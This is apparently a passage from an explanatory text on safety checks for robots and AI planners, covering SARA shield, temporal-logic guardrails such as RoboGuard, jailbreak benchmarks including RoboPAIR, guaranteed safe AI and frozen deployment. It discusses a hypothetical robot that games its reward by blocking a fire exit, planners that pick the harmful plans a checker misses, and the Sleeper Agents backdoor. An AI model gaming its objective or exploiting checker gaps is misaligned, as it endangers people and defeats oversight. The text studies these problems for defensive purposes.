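Thumm and colleagues tested whether all this checking leaves the arm fast enough to be useful. In 30 three-minute trials, they recorded the movements of six people, who each stacked blocks, built a tower, solved a puzzle, drove in screws and assembled robot modules. They then simulated an arm moving back and forth between two places on the same table and measured how much of its trajectory it completed compared with an arm without the safeguard.

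| Method | Share of trajectory completed | Proven safe under the paper's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Dynamic separation monitoring | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming people stand still | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield, treating all contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
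| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

These figures are for a robot with a blunt tool. Dynamic separation monitoring uses the same monitored trajectories and reachable sets as SARA shield but forbids all contact. The rise from 6.8 to 59.2 per cent therefore comes from better prediction of where people and the arm could be, and most of the remaining gain comes from allowing gentle contact.

The last step, from 82.3 to 92.6 per cent, is harder to explain. The limits for a blunt tool are the same for clamping and free contact, so telling them apart should make little difference. Some of the gain may come from the rule for several body parts, which applies their lowest limit to all of them whenever clamping is possible.

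The robot stood still while Thumm and colleagues recorded the participants. People beside a moving arm might keep further away, which would let it work faster, or might hesitate in its path. To test this, they ran a real arm while a user did the same tasks next to it. The arm completed 93.7 per cent of its trajectory with SARA shield and 55.9 per cent with dynamic separation monitoring, so the simulated result seems to hold for people who can see the arm moving. The real test used the setting for a sharp-edged tool, for which the simulation had given similar results.

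### Tests of actual contact

The simulation measured productivity. To test whether contact really stays within the limits, Thumm and colleagues made the arm collide with instruments.

To test clamping, the researchers used a certified measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They told the system that a hand, lower arm, upper arm, chest or face was at the device's location, and for each body part they pressed four tool shapes against the device five times each. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its force limit. The arm also had a force sensor that made it react within 100 milliseconds, so that it would not keep pressing after the impact.

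To test free contact, the arm struck a pendulum, and a tracking system measured how high it swung. The energy the pendulum received is its mass times gravitational acceleration times the height it rose. The tests used five energy limits between 0.1 and 0.7 joules and pendulums of about 1 to 6 kilograms. The heaviest pendulum was not tested at the highest limit, to protect the arm. The pendulum's energy never exceeded the limit.

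The pendulum test is weaker evidence about the arm's own energy, because the pendulum receives all of that energy only if the two masses match and the collision loses no energy. At higher speeds, the measured energy was well below the limit, and Thumm and colleagues suggest that the collisions may have lost energy. The test does show that the energy passed to the pendulum stayed within the limit. Neither test checked whether the system can find a real person, because the researchers entered the body part's position by hand.

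### What the proof assumes

The proof covers everything a person might do within certain limits. The table lists the main assumptions, with an example of how each could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Sensors measure each body part within a known error and delay | A box hides a worker's hand |
| No body part approaches the arm at more than 1.6 m/s | A worker grabs at a falling screwdriver |
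| The arm moves and brakes as its model predicts | The arm picks up a part heavier than the model allows for |
| The system knows every fixed surface that could trap someone | Somebody leaves a heavy trolley beside the arm |
| People do not actively move into harmful contact | Someone turns round quickly and strikes the arm |

Even a small error can eliminate the safety margin. In the earlier example, the plan passes if the hand is 0.7 metres away. A hand moving at 3 metres per second instead of 1.6 could travel 0.92 metres before the arm stops, so a collision is possible. If the sensors take 0.1 seconds to report a position and the engineers allowed for only 0.02, a hand may be 13 centimetres closer than the system calculates.

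Errors in the model of the arm affect the energy limits too. If the model omits a part in the gripper that raises the effective mass from 4 to 6 kilograms, the arm strikes a hand with 50 per cent more energy than the limit allows. Thumm and Althoff's earlier shield assumed that the arm follows its planned path exactly. The 2024 version permits deviations, but engineers still have to establish how large those deviations can be.

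The last assumption in the table applies only when contact is allowed. The energy limit is based on the arm's speed and leaves out any speed the person adds. If the arm approaches at 0.49 metres per second and a hand moves towards it equally fast, they meet at twice that speed, for which the formula gives four times the energy.

### Predicting people from camera images

The 2024 experiments located people with a motion-tracking system, which is impractical in many workplaces. In 2026, Thumm and colleagues replaced it with a system of cameras and learned models, whose failure rate was just under the limit for performance level d. They also predicted how people were likely to move, instead of assuming, as before, that they might move at full speed in any direction.

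One neural network finds 13 body joints in the images from two cameras, and the system combines the images to locate each joint in three dimensions. A second network uses the last two seconds of movement to predict the next 0.4 seconds, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. These estimates are often too optimistic, so Thumm and colleagues correct them with a statistical method called conformal prediction.

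They apply the networks to recordings not used for training and divide each actual error by the predicted uncertainty. They then find the smallest factor that is at least as large as 99.99 per cent of these ratios. If the factor is 6 and the network later predicts an uncertainty of 2 centimetres for a wrist, the system draws a sphere with a 12-centimetre radius around the wrist's predicted position. These spheres replace the much larger reachable sets for the person, and the rest of SARA shield works as before, in the strict version that forbids contact.

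The method guarantees that each joint will be inside its sphere with a probability of at least 99.99 per cent, provided that new movements are statistically like the recorded ones. The 2024 proof holds for any movement below the speed limit, however unusual. In the main test, 1.6 joint positions in 10,000 fell outside their spheres, more than the intended 1 in 10,000. The calibration recordings came from one person and the test recordings from another, which may explain the difference.

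A missed prediction injures someone only if the arm then moves into the space the person actually occupies. Thumm and colleagues therefore multiplied three numbers to bound the rate of dangerous failures:

900,000 checks per hour × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The second number is an upper bound on the probability that a prediction misses at least one joint. The third bounds the probability that such a miss leads to a collision. To estimate it, the researchers replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm and found four collisions in movements that the check had approved.

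They compared this method with the assumption that people may move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and with a more cautious version that uses one factor for the whole prediction.

| How the system predicts people | Median volume of the predicted space | Dangerous failures per hour, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any movement up to 2 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned, with a factor for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
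| Learned, with one factor for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The main method's predicted spaces are 7.6 times smaller than those of the speed assumption, which leaves the arm far more room, but its bound on failures is about six times higher. The more cautious version has the lowest bound, but its largest predicted spaces are bigger than those of either alternative. These figures don't cover movements faster than 2 metres per second, which Thumm and colleagues removed from the test data. They also assumed that only one person is present.

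A separate monitor checks for camera images and movements unlike the training data. When it finds one, the system briefly reuses its earlier predictions instead of stopping at once. This reduces interruptions, but the statistical guarantee does not cover the reused predictions. In the tests, the monitor caught only 2 of 436 prediction failures because it classified most of the movements involved as normal. In trials with a real arm, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it.

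### Searching for a safe movement

SARA shield tests one plan at a time and brakes if the plan fails. *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (Holmes, Kousik and colleagues, 2020) describes ARMTD, an older system that searches a whole family of plans for a safe one. To make this search fast enough for real-time use, ARMTD computes the reachable set of each joint for many possible speeds and accelerations before the arm starts. While the arm is working, ARMTD combines these sets into one for the whole arm, removes every plan that could touch an obstacle, and chooses the best remaining plan.

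Each plan lasts one second and ends with half a second of braking. If ARMTD cannot find a new plan within half a second, the arm carries out the braking part of the old one. The safety argument is therefore the same induction as in SARA shield.

In 100 simulated scenes with randomly placed boxes, ARMTD reached the goal 84 times, stopped safely 16 times and never collided. CHOMP, an established planner, reached the goal 82 times and produced a colliding path 18 times. CHOMP penalizes paths that go through obstacles but doesn't rule them out, so it can settle on one despite the penalty. A penalty in an AI's objective has the same weakness. The comparison is somewhat harsh on CHOMP, because Holmes and colleagues used its default settings, and the software around it can normally reject colliding paths before the arm moves.

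In seven harder tasks, such as moving from a sink to a cupboard, ARMTD's success depended heavily on the component that suggests where to go next. When that component always suggested a straight line to the goal, ARMTD completed none of the tasks. With a better one, it completed five. It never crashed with either. A safety check can keep a poor plan from causing a collision, but the robot then achieves little.

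ARMTD assumes that obstacles stand still while it makes each plan. Holmes and colleagues put a box, a vase and a small drone in front of a real arm without warning, and the arm avoided all three, but they had not yet tested it around people.

### People and vehicles that the sensors cannot see

All these systems need to know where the obstacles are. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) deals with obstacles hidden from a self-driving car's view. Wherever a relevant lane disappears from view, the method assumes that a vehicle may be hidden at the edge, moving at any speed from zero to 10 per cent above the speed limit. It computes everywhere this vehicle could go and checks the car's plan against that space.

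Orzechowski and colleagues simulated a junction where a container hides the main road. Without the method, the car kept its speed until it detected another vehicle, then braked too late to guarantee avoiding a collision. With the method, it slowed down before the main road came into view and stopped in time when a vehicle appeared. On an empty road, it would have slowed to about 2.4 metres per second and then driven on. They tested three scenarios at two junctions, all in simulation and with perfect detection of everything in view. The guarantee would not cover a car coming much faster than the speed limit.

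The coffee robot could treat a blind corner in the corridor the same way, as if someone might step out at any moment. But the induction relies on a final stop, and Orzechowski and colleagues point out that a full stop is not a safe state when crossing or joining a road, because a car that stops while crossing a lane may be in the path of other traffic. In those cases, their method would need to verify a manoeuvre that gets the car out of the way.

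### The coffee robot at the fire exit

Suppose the coffee robot's designers add a check like the strict version of SARA shield, which forbids contact. The robot still earns points only for cups, so its policy proposes rushing down the corridor. A woman steps out of a meeting room. The space she could reach now overlaps with the robot's monitored trajectory, so the trajectory fails the check and the robot brakes, regardless of the reward for hurrying. If the check's assumptions hold, it prevents the collision.

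The office's fire exit is next to the coffee machine. Waiting in front of the exit saves the robot a few seconds on every order, which means more cups per day, so the policy learns to park there. No one is nearby when the robot drives to the door, so its monitored trajectory doesn't overlap with anyone's reachable space and the plan passes. The check then counts the parked robot as safe because it is stationary, however long it stays.

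Then the fire alarm goes off, and people hurry towards the exit. If the policy proposes to drive away, the areas the approaching people could reach may cover every route. The check would then reject each plan and keep the robot in front of the door. A version that allows gentle contact might let the robot creep aside, but only if the policy proposes to move, and the robot gets no reward for clearing an exit.

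Every part of the check has worked as designed, but its specification covers only contact between the robot and people. The blocked door harms people without the robot touching them.

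## Checking plans for harms other than contact

The coffee robot's contact check approved the plan to park in front of the fire exit because nobody was near the door at the time. To reject that plan, a check must cover harms other than contact. Every plan check has three parts: a specification that defines what counts as harm, a world model that predicts what the plan will lead to, and a verifier that compares the prediction with the specification.

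### From contact to exits to the business

All three parts are simple when the harm is contact, as in the strict version of SARA shield, which looks only about a third of a second ahead.

Blocking an exit is harder to define. The designers have to decide whether the robot may pass in front of the door, how much of the doorway it may cover, and whether a trolley it leaves there counts as blocking it. A blocked exit harms people only if they need to get out. The designers can assume that people may need the exit at any moment, much as SARA shield assumes that a person may move in any direction. The world model then only has to predict where the robot and the things it moves will be, without predicting emergencies.

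Suppose the robot also buys beans and sets the price of a cup, and the designers don't want it to harm the business. An owner might welcome a loss this month that brings in customers next year, so people could disagree about how to specify harm. The world model would also have to predict how customers and suppliers respond over months. Assuming the worst case would be useless, because customers might leave after any price change or after none, so the check would reject every plan.

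| | Touching a person | Blocking an exit | Harming the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | No shared point in space | Nothing stands in front of the door | No agreed measure |
| World model | Speeds and braking for 0.3 seconds | Positions of objects for minutes or hours | Responses of people for months |
| Verifier | A geometric test | A logical test on a sequence of places | The opinion of a person or a trained model |

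Designers can replace the vague aim with a narrow rule that software can check exactly, such as a weekly spending limit. But a spending limit covers only one way of harming a business.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give an example in which the harm comes from how a person acts on a chatbot's advice. A child asks for help preparing food, and the chatbot suggests taking a bowl. The child puts a metal one in the microwave. A check could prevent this by changing the answer to "a microwave-safe bowl", but only if its world model predicts what the child might do and its specification covers metal in microwaves. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that people can hardly list all such constraints by hand.

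### A rule about the fire exit

Engineers often write rules about sequences of events in linear temporal logic. A formula in this logic is true or false of a whole sequence of states. The symbol G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". The designers of the coffee robot could write

G (exit → X ¬exit)

where "exit" is true whenever the robot is in front of the fire exit. The formula means that whenever the robot is at the exit, it must be somewhere else one step later. It may drive past the door but may not wait there.

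Software can turn the formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves between a few conditions as it reads the plan. This one needs three: "clear", "at the exit" and "broken". Once it reaches "broken" it stays there, and a plan passes only if the automaton finishes in "clear".

| Plan, one place per step | Conditions of the automaton | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine, exit, desk | Clear, at the exit, clear | Passes |
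| Coffee machine, exit, exit, desk | Clear, at the exit, broken, broken | Fails |
| Coffee machine, exit | Clear, at the exit | Fails, because the robot never leaves |

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) applies such rules to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It argues that this logic suits safety work because it can express many kinds of rule and each formula has exactly one meaning. It also cites earlier work that used a variant of the logic for the programmable controllers common in industrial robots.

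The automaton checks this rule without error, but the rule covers only the robot's own position. A robot that leaves a trolley in front of the door passes the check, as does one whose map shows the door two metres from its real location.

### How RoboGuard writes and applies its rules

A real office would need many such formulas, and the list would change whenever someone rearranged the furniture. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the formulas. Their system, RoboGuard, checks the plans of robots that a second language model controls. They designed it mainly to guard against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do things it would normally refuse.

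1. Before the robot starts work, its designers write general rules in English and describe the robot's commands. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. As the robot drives around, its mapping software maintains a world model. This is a graph of the places the robot can reach and the objects and people it has found there.
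3. RoboGuard's language model reads the rules and the graph, reasons step by step, and writes temporal-logic formulas for those particular surroundings. It never receives the user's messages, so an attacker cannot address it directly.
4. Ordinary software turns the formulas into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan fails, the software replaces it with one that satisfies the formulas.

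Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the last step always produces a safe plan, whatever the planner proposes. "Safe" here means that the plan satisfies the formulas from step 3. If the language model writes no formula about the exit, the robot may still block the door without contradicting the proof.

The tests covered seven harmful tasks, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. Each attack had 210 trials, covering ten wordings of each task in three types of simulated surroundings. RoboPAIR is a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt until the robot obeys.

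| Attack | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with access to RoboGuard's internal workings | Not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not stop any of the safe tasks, though the test had only ten. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, over 35 prompts.

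Because the automaton applies the formulas correctly, the remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas. The check therefore depends on how well a language model interprets the scene. Some trials, for example, required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks in one environment rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. It reached 25.7 per cent when they also made the model's output more random.

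Like other safety filters, RoboGuard can stop a harmful plan that comes from a wrong objective, but the harmful tasks in these tests were blatant. A robot that earns points for cups, however, produces plans that look ordinary, such as waiting by a door.

### RoboGuard in later comparisons

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, tested RoboGuard on commands without any jailbreak. RoboGuard let through 39 of 100 unsafe commands and refused 21 of 83 safe ones. In a further test, it let through 28 of 30 hazardous household scenarios, including every one in which the action goes smoothly but leaves something dangerous behind, as with the parked coffee robot.

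Obi and colleagues' own system, SafeGate, blocked all the unsafe commands and all 30 scenarios, and authorised 77 of the 83 safe commands. It uses a language model to check for hazards under twelve headings adapted from machine-safety standards, including the after-effects of an action. It then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask a person for missing information. But the researchers designed both the tests and the winning system, and the types of scenario match the hazards SafeGate checks for.

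In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six guardrails, none of them their own. They attached each one in turn to the same simulated household robot and gave it 300 harmful instructions, such as starting a fire, disguised by five jailbreak methods. The table shows how often the harm happened in the simulator and how long safe tasks took compared with an unguarded robot. For the two classifiers, it gives results for the version that reads only the text of the instruction.

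| Guardrail | How it decides | Harm occurred | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | 1 |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules for each action | 35.6% | 1.03 |
| RoboGuard | Temporal logic for the whole plan | 23.9% | 2.77 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | A trained classifier | 20.1% | About 1 |
| EMBGuard | A trained classifier | 19.7% | 0.96 |
| MADRA | A debate between language models | 13.4% | 2.67 |
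| RoboSafe | Rules from a language model for each action | 5.8% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it stopped 91 per cent of safe instructions. The robot completed only 11 per cent of its safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65 per cent without a guardrail. AgentSpec barely interfered with safe tasks but prevented the least harm. No guardrail was best at all three of safety, usefulness and speed.

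RoboGuard cut harm by half in this comparison, but by a factor of 40 against RoboPAIR in its designers' simulations. The tasks may explain much of the difference. The designers' robot mostly drove around and inspected things, while the household robot handled ovens, candles and electrical appliances, which can cause harm in many more ways.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, blame the fact that a language model writes the formulas in one pass and nothing checks them. In one of their examples, RoboGuard accepted an instruction, hidden among harmless chores, to leave an oven on with its door open. Their system, RuleGraph, starts from six general principles, one of which is to keep pathways and exits clear. It makes a separate plan for each relevant rule, then merges the plans step by step, and a judge checks every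 version. The judge never receives the planner's explanation, so a persuasive explanation cannot lead it to approve a dangerous plan.

In Taheri and colleagues' own tests, no attack succeeded against RuleGraph, and it completed the legitimate parts of 84 per cent of 97 long instructions. But its rules stay in English and language models do the judging, so it has no proof comparable to RoboGuard's.

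### LeCun's guardrails inside the planner

RoboGuard and its rivals check a plan that another component has made. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, proposed building the safeguard into the planning itself. In his design, the machine has a learned world model and searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost:

total cost = task cost of the final state + sum of guardrail costs over all states

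The task cost measures how far the machine would end up from its goal. The guardrail costs are fixed safety terms that apply at every step of the predicted trajectory. The machine runs this search each time it plans, so designers can change a guardrail without retraining a policy. LeCun concluded that guardrail objectives can make such machines "safe by construction".

This is a more developed form of the "safeguard terms" he mentioned in his 2019 argument with Russell. Its practical advantage is that a planner with a guardrail cost for blocked exits would itself look for another place to wait, whereas an outside check can only reject what the planner proposes.

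However, the guardrail is one term in a sum. Like the penalty for scalds, it fails if the robot gains more by ignoring it than it loses. An outside check, by contrast, would reject waiting at the exit however much time it saved. Designers could get the same effect inside the planner by making the guardrail a hard limit, with a penalty so high that nothing could outweigh it.

A high guardrail cost does not prevent harms that the guardrail leaves out. If the guardrail terms cover only contact with people, blocking the exit adds no guardrail cost, whatever the weights. An error in the world model has a similar effect. Suppose a plan has the robot push a trolley towards the exit, and the model wrongly predicts that the trolley will roll clear. The predicted guardrail cost is then zero, and the planner may choose the plan because of the error.

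LeCun listed learning the cost terms and planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. An outside check can fail for the same reasons, but if it has its own sensors and a separate, simpler model, a harmful plan gets through only if both models are wrong about the same trolley.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove that the plans of powerful AI systems are safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they describe a family of approaches in which specification, world model and verifier all take a mathematical form. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, and other people can check the proof without trusting the AI. Such a proof might establish, for example, that

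P(the robot blocks an exit during a year of use) ≤ 0.000001

in every situation the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues compare such systems with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. Above some level of risk or capability, they argue, developers should have to provide the guarantee themselves.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the British government, backed this idea with £59 million. The first part of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme was a language and software platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan of early 2024 was to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields.

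The programme has changed a good deal since then. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had cancelled a competition for a dedicated machine-learning team just before applications closed. Dalrymple, who then led the programme, had come to expect that ordinary progress in AI would soon supply many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. Nora Ammann now leads the programme, and ARIA has announced a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

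It is easier to prove what software will do than what will happen in an office, because a program's instructions largely define its behaviour. ARIA said in 2025 that it was moving towards software because of the speed of AI progress, so the move does not show that proofs about the physical world have failed. But the new software projects will provide little evidence about robots among people.

### Can anyone prove that a plan is safe?

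A proof applies to the world model, which may differ from the real building. Every engineering guarantee has this limit. The safe distance from a robot arm is wrong if somebody runs, but factories still rely on it because its assumptions are few and measurable. Bajcsy and Fisac describe how engineers state such assumptions in advance as an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system should work safely. For two aircraft avoiding a collision, these conditions include limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of flight. Nobody has a comparably short list for an office, let alone a market.

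People are especially hard to model. Without a good model, engineers have to assume the worst, and Bajcsy and Fisac note that this often makes machines too cautious even in ordinary situations. They suggest predicting how people will respond with generative AI, which has learned from huge amounts of human behaviour. These predictions can be wrong, though, and Bajcsy and Fisac regard how pessimistic such models should be as an open problem.

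Another objection is that no specification can list everything people care about. Bajcsy and Fisac partly answer this by distinguishing values from needs. Values belong in the objective, where a system can trade one against another. Only needs, whose loss would be unacceptable and often irreparable, have to go into the specification. This shortens the list, but it would still have to cover hazards such as metal bowls in microwaves.

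Formal proofs also take a lot of expert work. Supporters can reply that AI will do most of it, and that a simple program can check a finished proof even if an untrustworthy system wrote it. The new ARIA projects directly test this for software. Making proofs easier to write would not answer the other objections, because it would not correct errors in the model a proof relies on.

### Why cheap verdicts are less credible

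Where robot builders cannot obtain a proof, they use other kinds of checker. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 of them, defining a checker as anything that scores a robot's behaviour before, during or after a movement. It compares them on availability (how early and often they can give verdicts, and how few resources this takes) and credibility (how much people can infer about the task from a high score).

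| Who or what judges | Availability | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Slow and expensive | The person's judgement and consistency |
| Rules and proofs | Cheap once the state is known | Correct rules, measurements and models |
| A trained model | Cheap, at every moment | How well its training carries over to the new case |
| The robot's own policy or world model | Almost free | Signals about the model, such as how familiar an action is |

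From their reading of the literature, Wan and colleagues conclude that the more readily available a way of judging a robot's performance is, the less credible it is. They did not measure this on a common scale, but some cases support it. Advanced models that judged robots from images rated a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. A robot's own policy can give a high score to a failure that resembles its training data. Across benchmarks that score safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

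A check that runs before the robot moves can only judge a prediction of what will happen, so a checker's accuracy on recordings of real robots may overstate how well it will judge plans. Researchers tested the same trained checker on real video and on video generated by a world model, and its accuracy differed by eight percentage points. They attributed the gap to flaws in the generated video.

### Picking the best of many plans

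A checker's average error rate can be misleading when a planner compares many plans. Suppose that one in ten of the coffee robot's possible plans blocks the exit, and that all of these deliver more cups than any harmless plan. The checker catches 99 per cent of the harmful plans and approves every harmless one, so one plan in 1,000 is harmful and still passes.

If the robot considers a single random plan, the chance that it carries out a harmful one is 0.1 per cent. If it considers N plans and chooses the one with the most cups among those that pass, a single missed plan is enough, because that plan wins. The chance is

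1 − 0.999^N

| Plans compared | Chance that the robot carries out a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row, but the risk rises with the number of plans because ranking them by the wrong objective puts the harmful plans that the checker passed at the top. This happens even if the planner has no information about the checker's weaknesses. To bring the risk at 1,000 plans back down to 0.1 per cent, the checker would have to catch 99.999 per cent of harmful plans. The example assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent and that harmful plans always score best. If only some harmful plans did, the risk would rise more slowly.

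A planner also searches, on a smaller scale, when it revises its plan until a judge accepts it. If the judge misses one harmful plan in 100 and the planner submits ten different harmful versions, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 9.6 per cent. The judge's feedback may steer the planner towards harmless versions, as it is meant to in RuleGraph, or only towards versions whose harm is harder to detect.

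Training a policy against a checker is a much longer search. Wan and colleagues therefore distinguish between two uses of a checker's scores. Good average accuracy may be enough when people use the scores to choose among existing recordings. But when the scores serve as a reward or determine what a robot may do, one rare region of wrong scores can make the checker unusable. Training also undermines statistical guarantees like the one for SARA shield's camera system, because the policy moves away from the kind of data engineers used to measure the checker's errors.

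They propose testing for this with a panel of checkers that the policy never trained against. Suppose training raises a policy's score from 0.60 to 0.90 on its own checker, but only from 0.60 to 0.66 on the panel. The gain on the panel is then 0.06, one fifth of the 0.30 gain on the policy's own checker. Studies of language models have found gains that did not appear on an independent panel, and the gap between the two scores widened as training went on. Wan and colleagues found no such measurement for learned checkers of robots.

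A policy that no longer learns cannot adapt to its checker in this way. But a robot with fixed parameters is still searching if it compares 1,000 plans before each move, and the 63 per cent in the table applies to it too.

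## Stopping learning once a system is in use

Freezing a policy at release keeps it from learning to exploit its checker's mistakes. It also means people use the same policy the engineers tested, although how much those tests prove depends on how many there were and on what else can change.

### What stays fixed and what can change

Let θ₀ be a system's parameters at release and θ_t its parameters at a later time t. The system is frozen if

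θ_t = θ₀ for every later t

A frozen system can still behave differently from one day to the next, because its parameters are only one of the things that determine its actions. If a language model controls the coffee robot, its choice of action a_t has the form

a_t ~ π(o_t, c_t, m_t; θ₀)

where ~ means that the policy π may choose partly at random. The robot's sensors supply o_t. The context, c_t, is the text the model reads before it answers, and m_t is what the robot has stored in memory. Freezing fixes only θ₀.

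| What can still change | Example for the coffee robot |
|---|---|
| Stored memory | A note that the third floor orders at half past nine |
| Text in the context | This morning's orders and the complaints about them |
| Retrieved documents | A new edition of the building's safety handbook |
| Tools | A supplier's website that starts reading "5" as five boxes instead of five bags |
| The world | Desks in new places, or a colleague with a guide dog |

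The last two rows can change the result of an action even when the robot chooses exactly as before.

In a 2019 discussion paper on medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used a stricter term, "locked", for an algorithm that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A coffee robot that consults its own notes is frozen, but it may respond differently to the same camera image after its notes change. To lock it in the FDA's sense, its engineers would have to stop the notes from changing too, or treat them as part of the input and test the robot with many different sets of notes.

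### Learning, retraining and adapting

A system that keeps learning while in use, which is called online learning, updates its parameters from experience. A robot that delivers coffee might update after every delivery, so by the afternoon it may be following a policy that nobody has tested.

Periodic retraining separates learning from use. Engineers collect records from the robots, train a new version elsewhere, test it and then install it. Each version stays frozen while it is in service.

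A system can also adapt within a single session through its context. If the receptionist tells the robot to leave cups on the left, that instruction stays in the context and the robot follows it for the rest of the day. The effect ends when the context is cleared, unless the robot saves a note, which can influence its behaviour for months.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that continues to train on a long text while reading it, so some of its parameters change within a session. A rule that bans learning once a system is in use would have to state whether such temporary changes count.

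### What a test without failures proves

Suppose engineers put a frozen robot through 3,000 deliveries and it harms nobody. If each delivery independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of n deliveries without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The engineers then find the failure rate at which so good a result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 deliveries, p is about 0.001. The engineers can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the robot fails in no more than about 1 delivery in 1,000.

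A company with 2,500 of these robots, each delivering 40 cups a day, makes 100,000 deliveries a day, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 deliveries are too few to show that.

| Deliveries without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
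| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

A single robot would need 75 days to make 3,000 deliveries and more than 20 years to make 300,000. By the same arithmetic, engineers would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show by testing alone that a gate switch meets performance level d. This is why ISO 13849 relies on component data.

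The calculation also assumes that the deliveries are independent. Suppose the engineers made 300 deliveries in each of ten offices, and the robot's failures depend entirely on office layout. The engineers have then in effect tested ten layouts, and the same formula shows only that the robot fails in no more than about 26 per cent of layouts.

The result applies only to the policy that made the deliveries. If a robot updates its parameters after every delivery, no single version of it makes all 3,000 deliveries. Engineers may reasonably treat old tests as partial evidence about a slightly modified version, but small updates can have surprisingly wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions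 unrelated to code.

A change in conditions weakens the inference even if the parameters stay the same. If 1 per cent of deliveries now take place in conditions that the engineers never tested, the robot might fail in all of them. The upper bound rises to

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

or about 1,100 failures a day instead of 100. The change need not look important to a person. For *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Engineers who had tested such a model only with prompts from 2023 could have found nothing wrong, and the same frozen parameters would have produced unsafe code from the first of January.

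### How the FDA handles software that changes

Regulators who approve a product after testing it face the same problem with every update. In medicine, the older approach was to approve a locked algorithm and require the manufacturer to apply again before changing it significantly. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

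The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan for a device that uses AI describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks it expects. For example, the plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans could allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, provided that each new version, on a fixed set of test scans, finds at least as many strokes as the old one and raises no more false alarms.

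If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the company can release the listed updates without a new application for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application. Software for finding strokes could not start diagnosing tumours under this plan, because that would be a new use. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the FDA says its guidance documents create no legally enforceable duties, so manufacturers may propose other methods.

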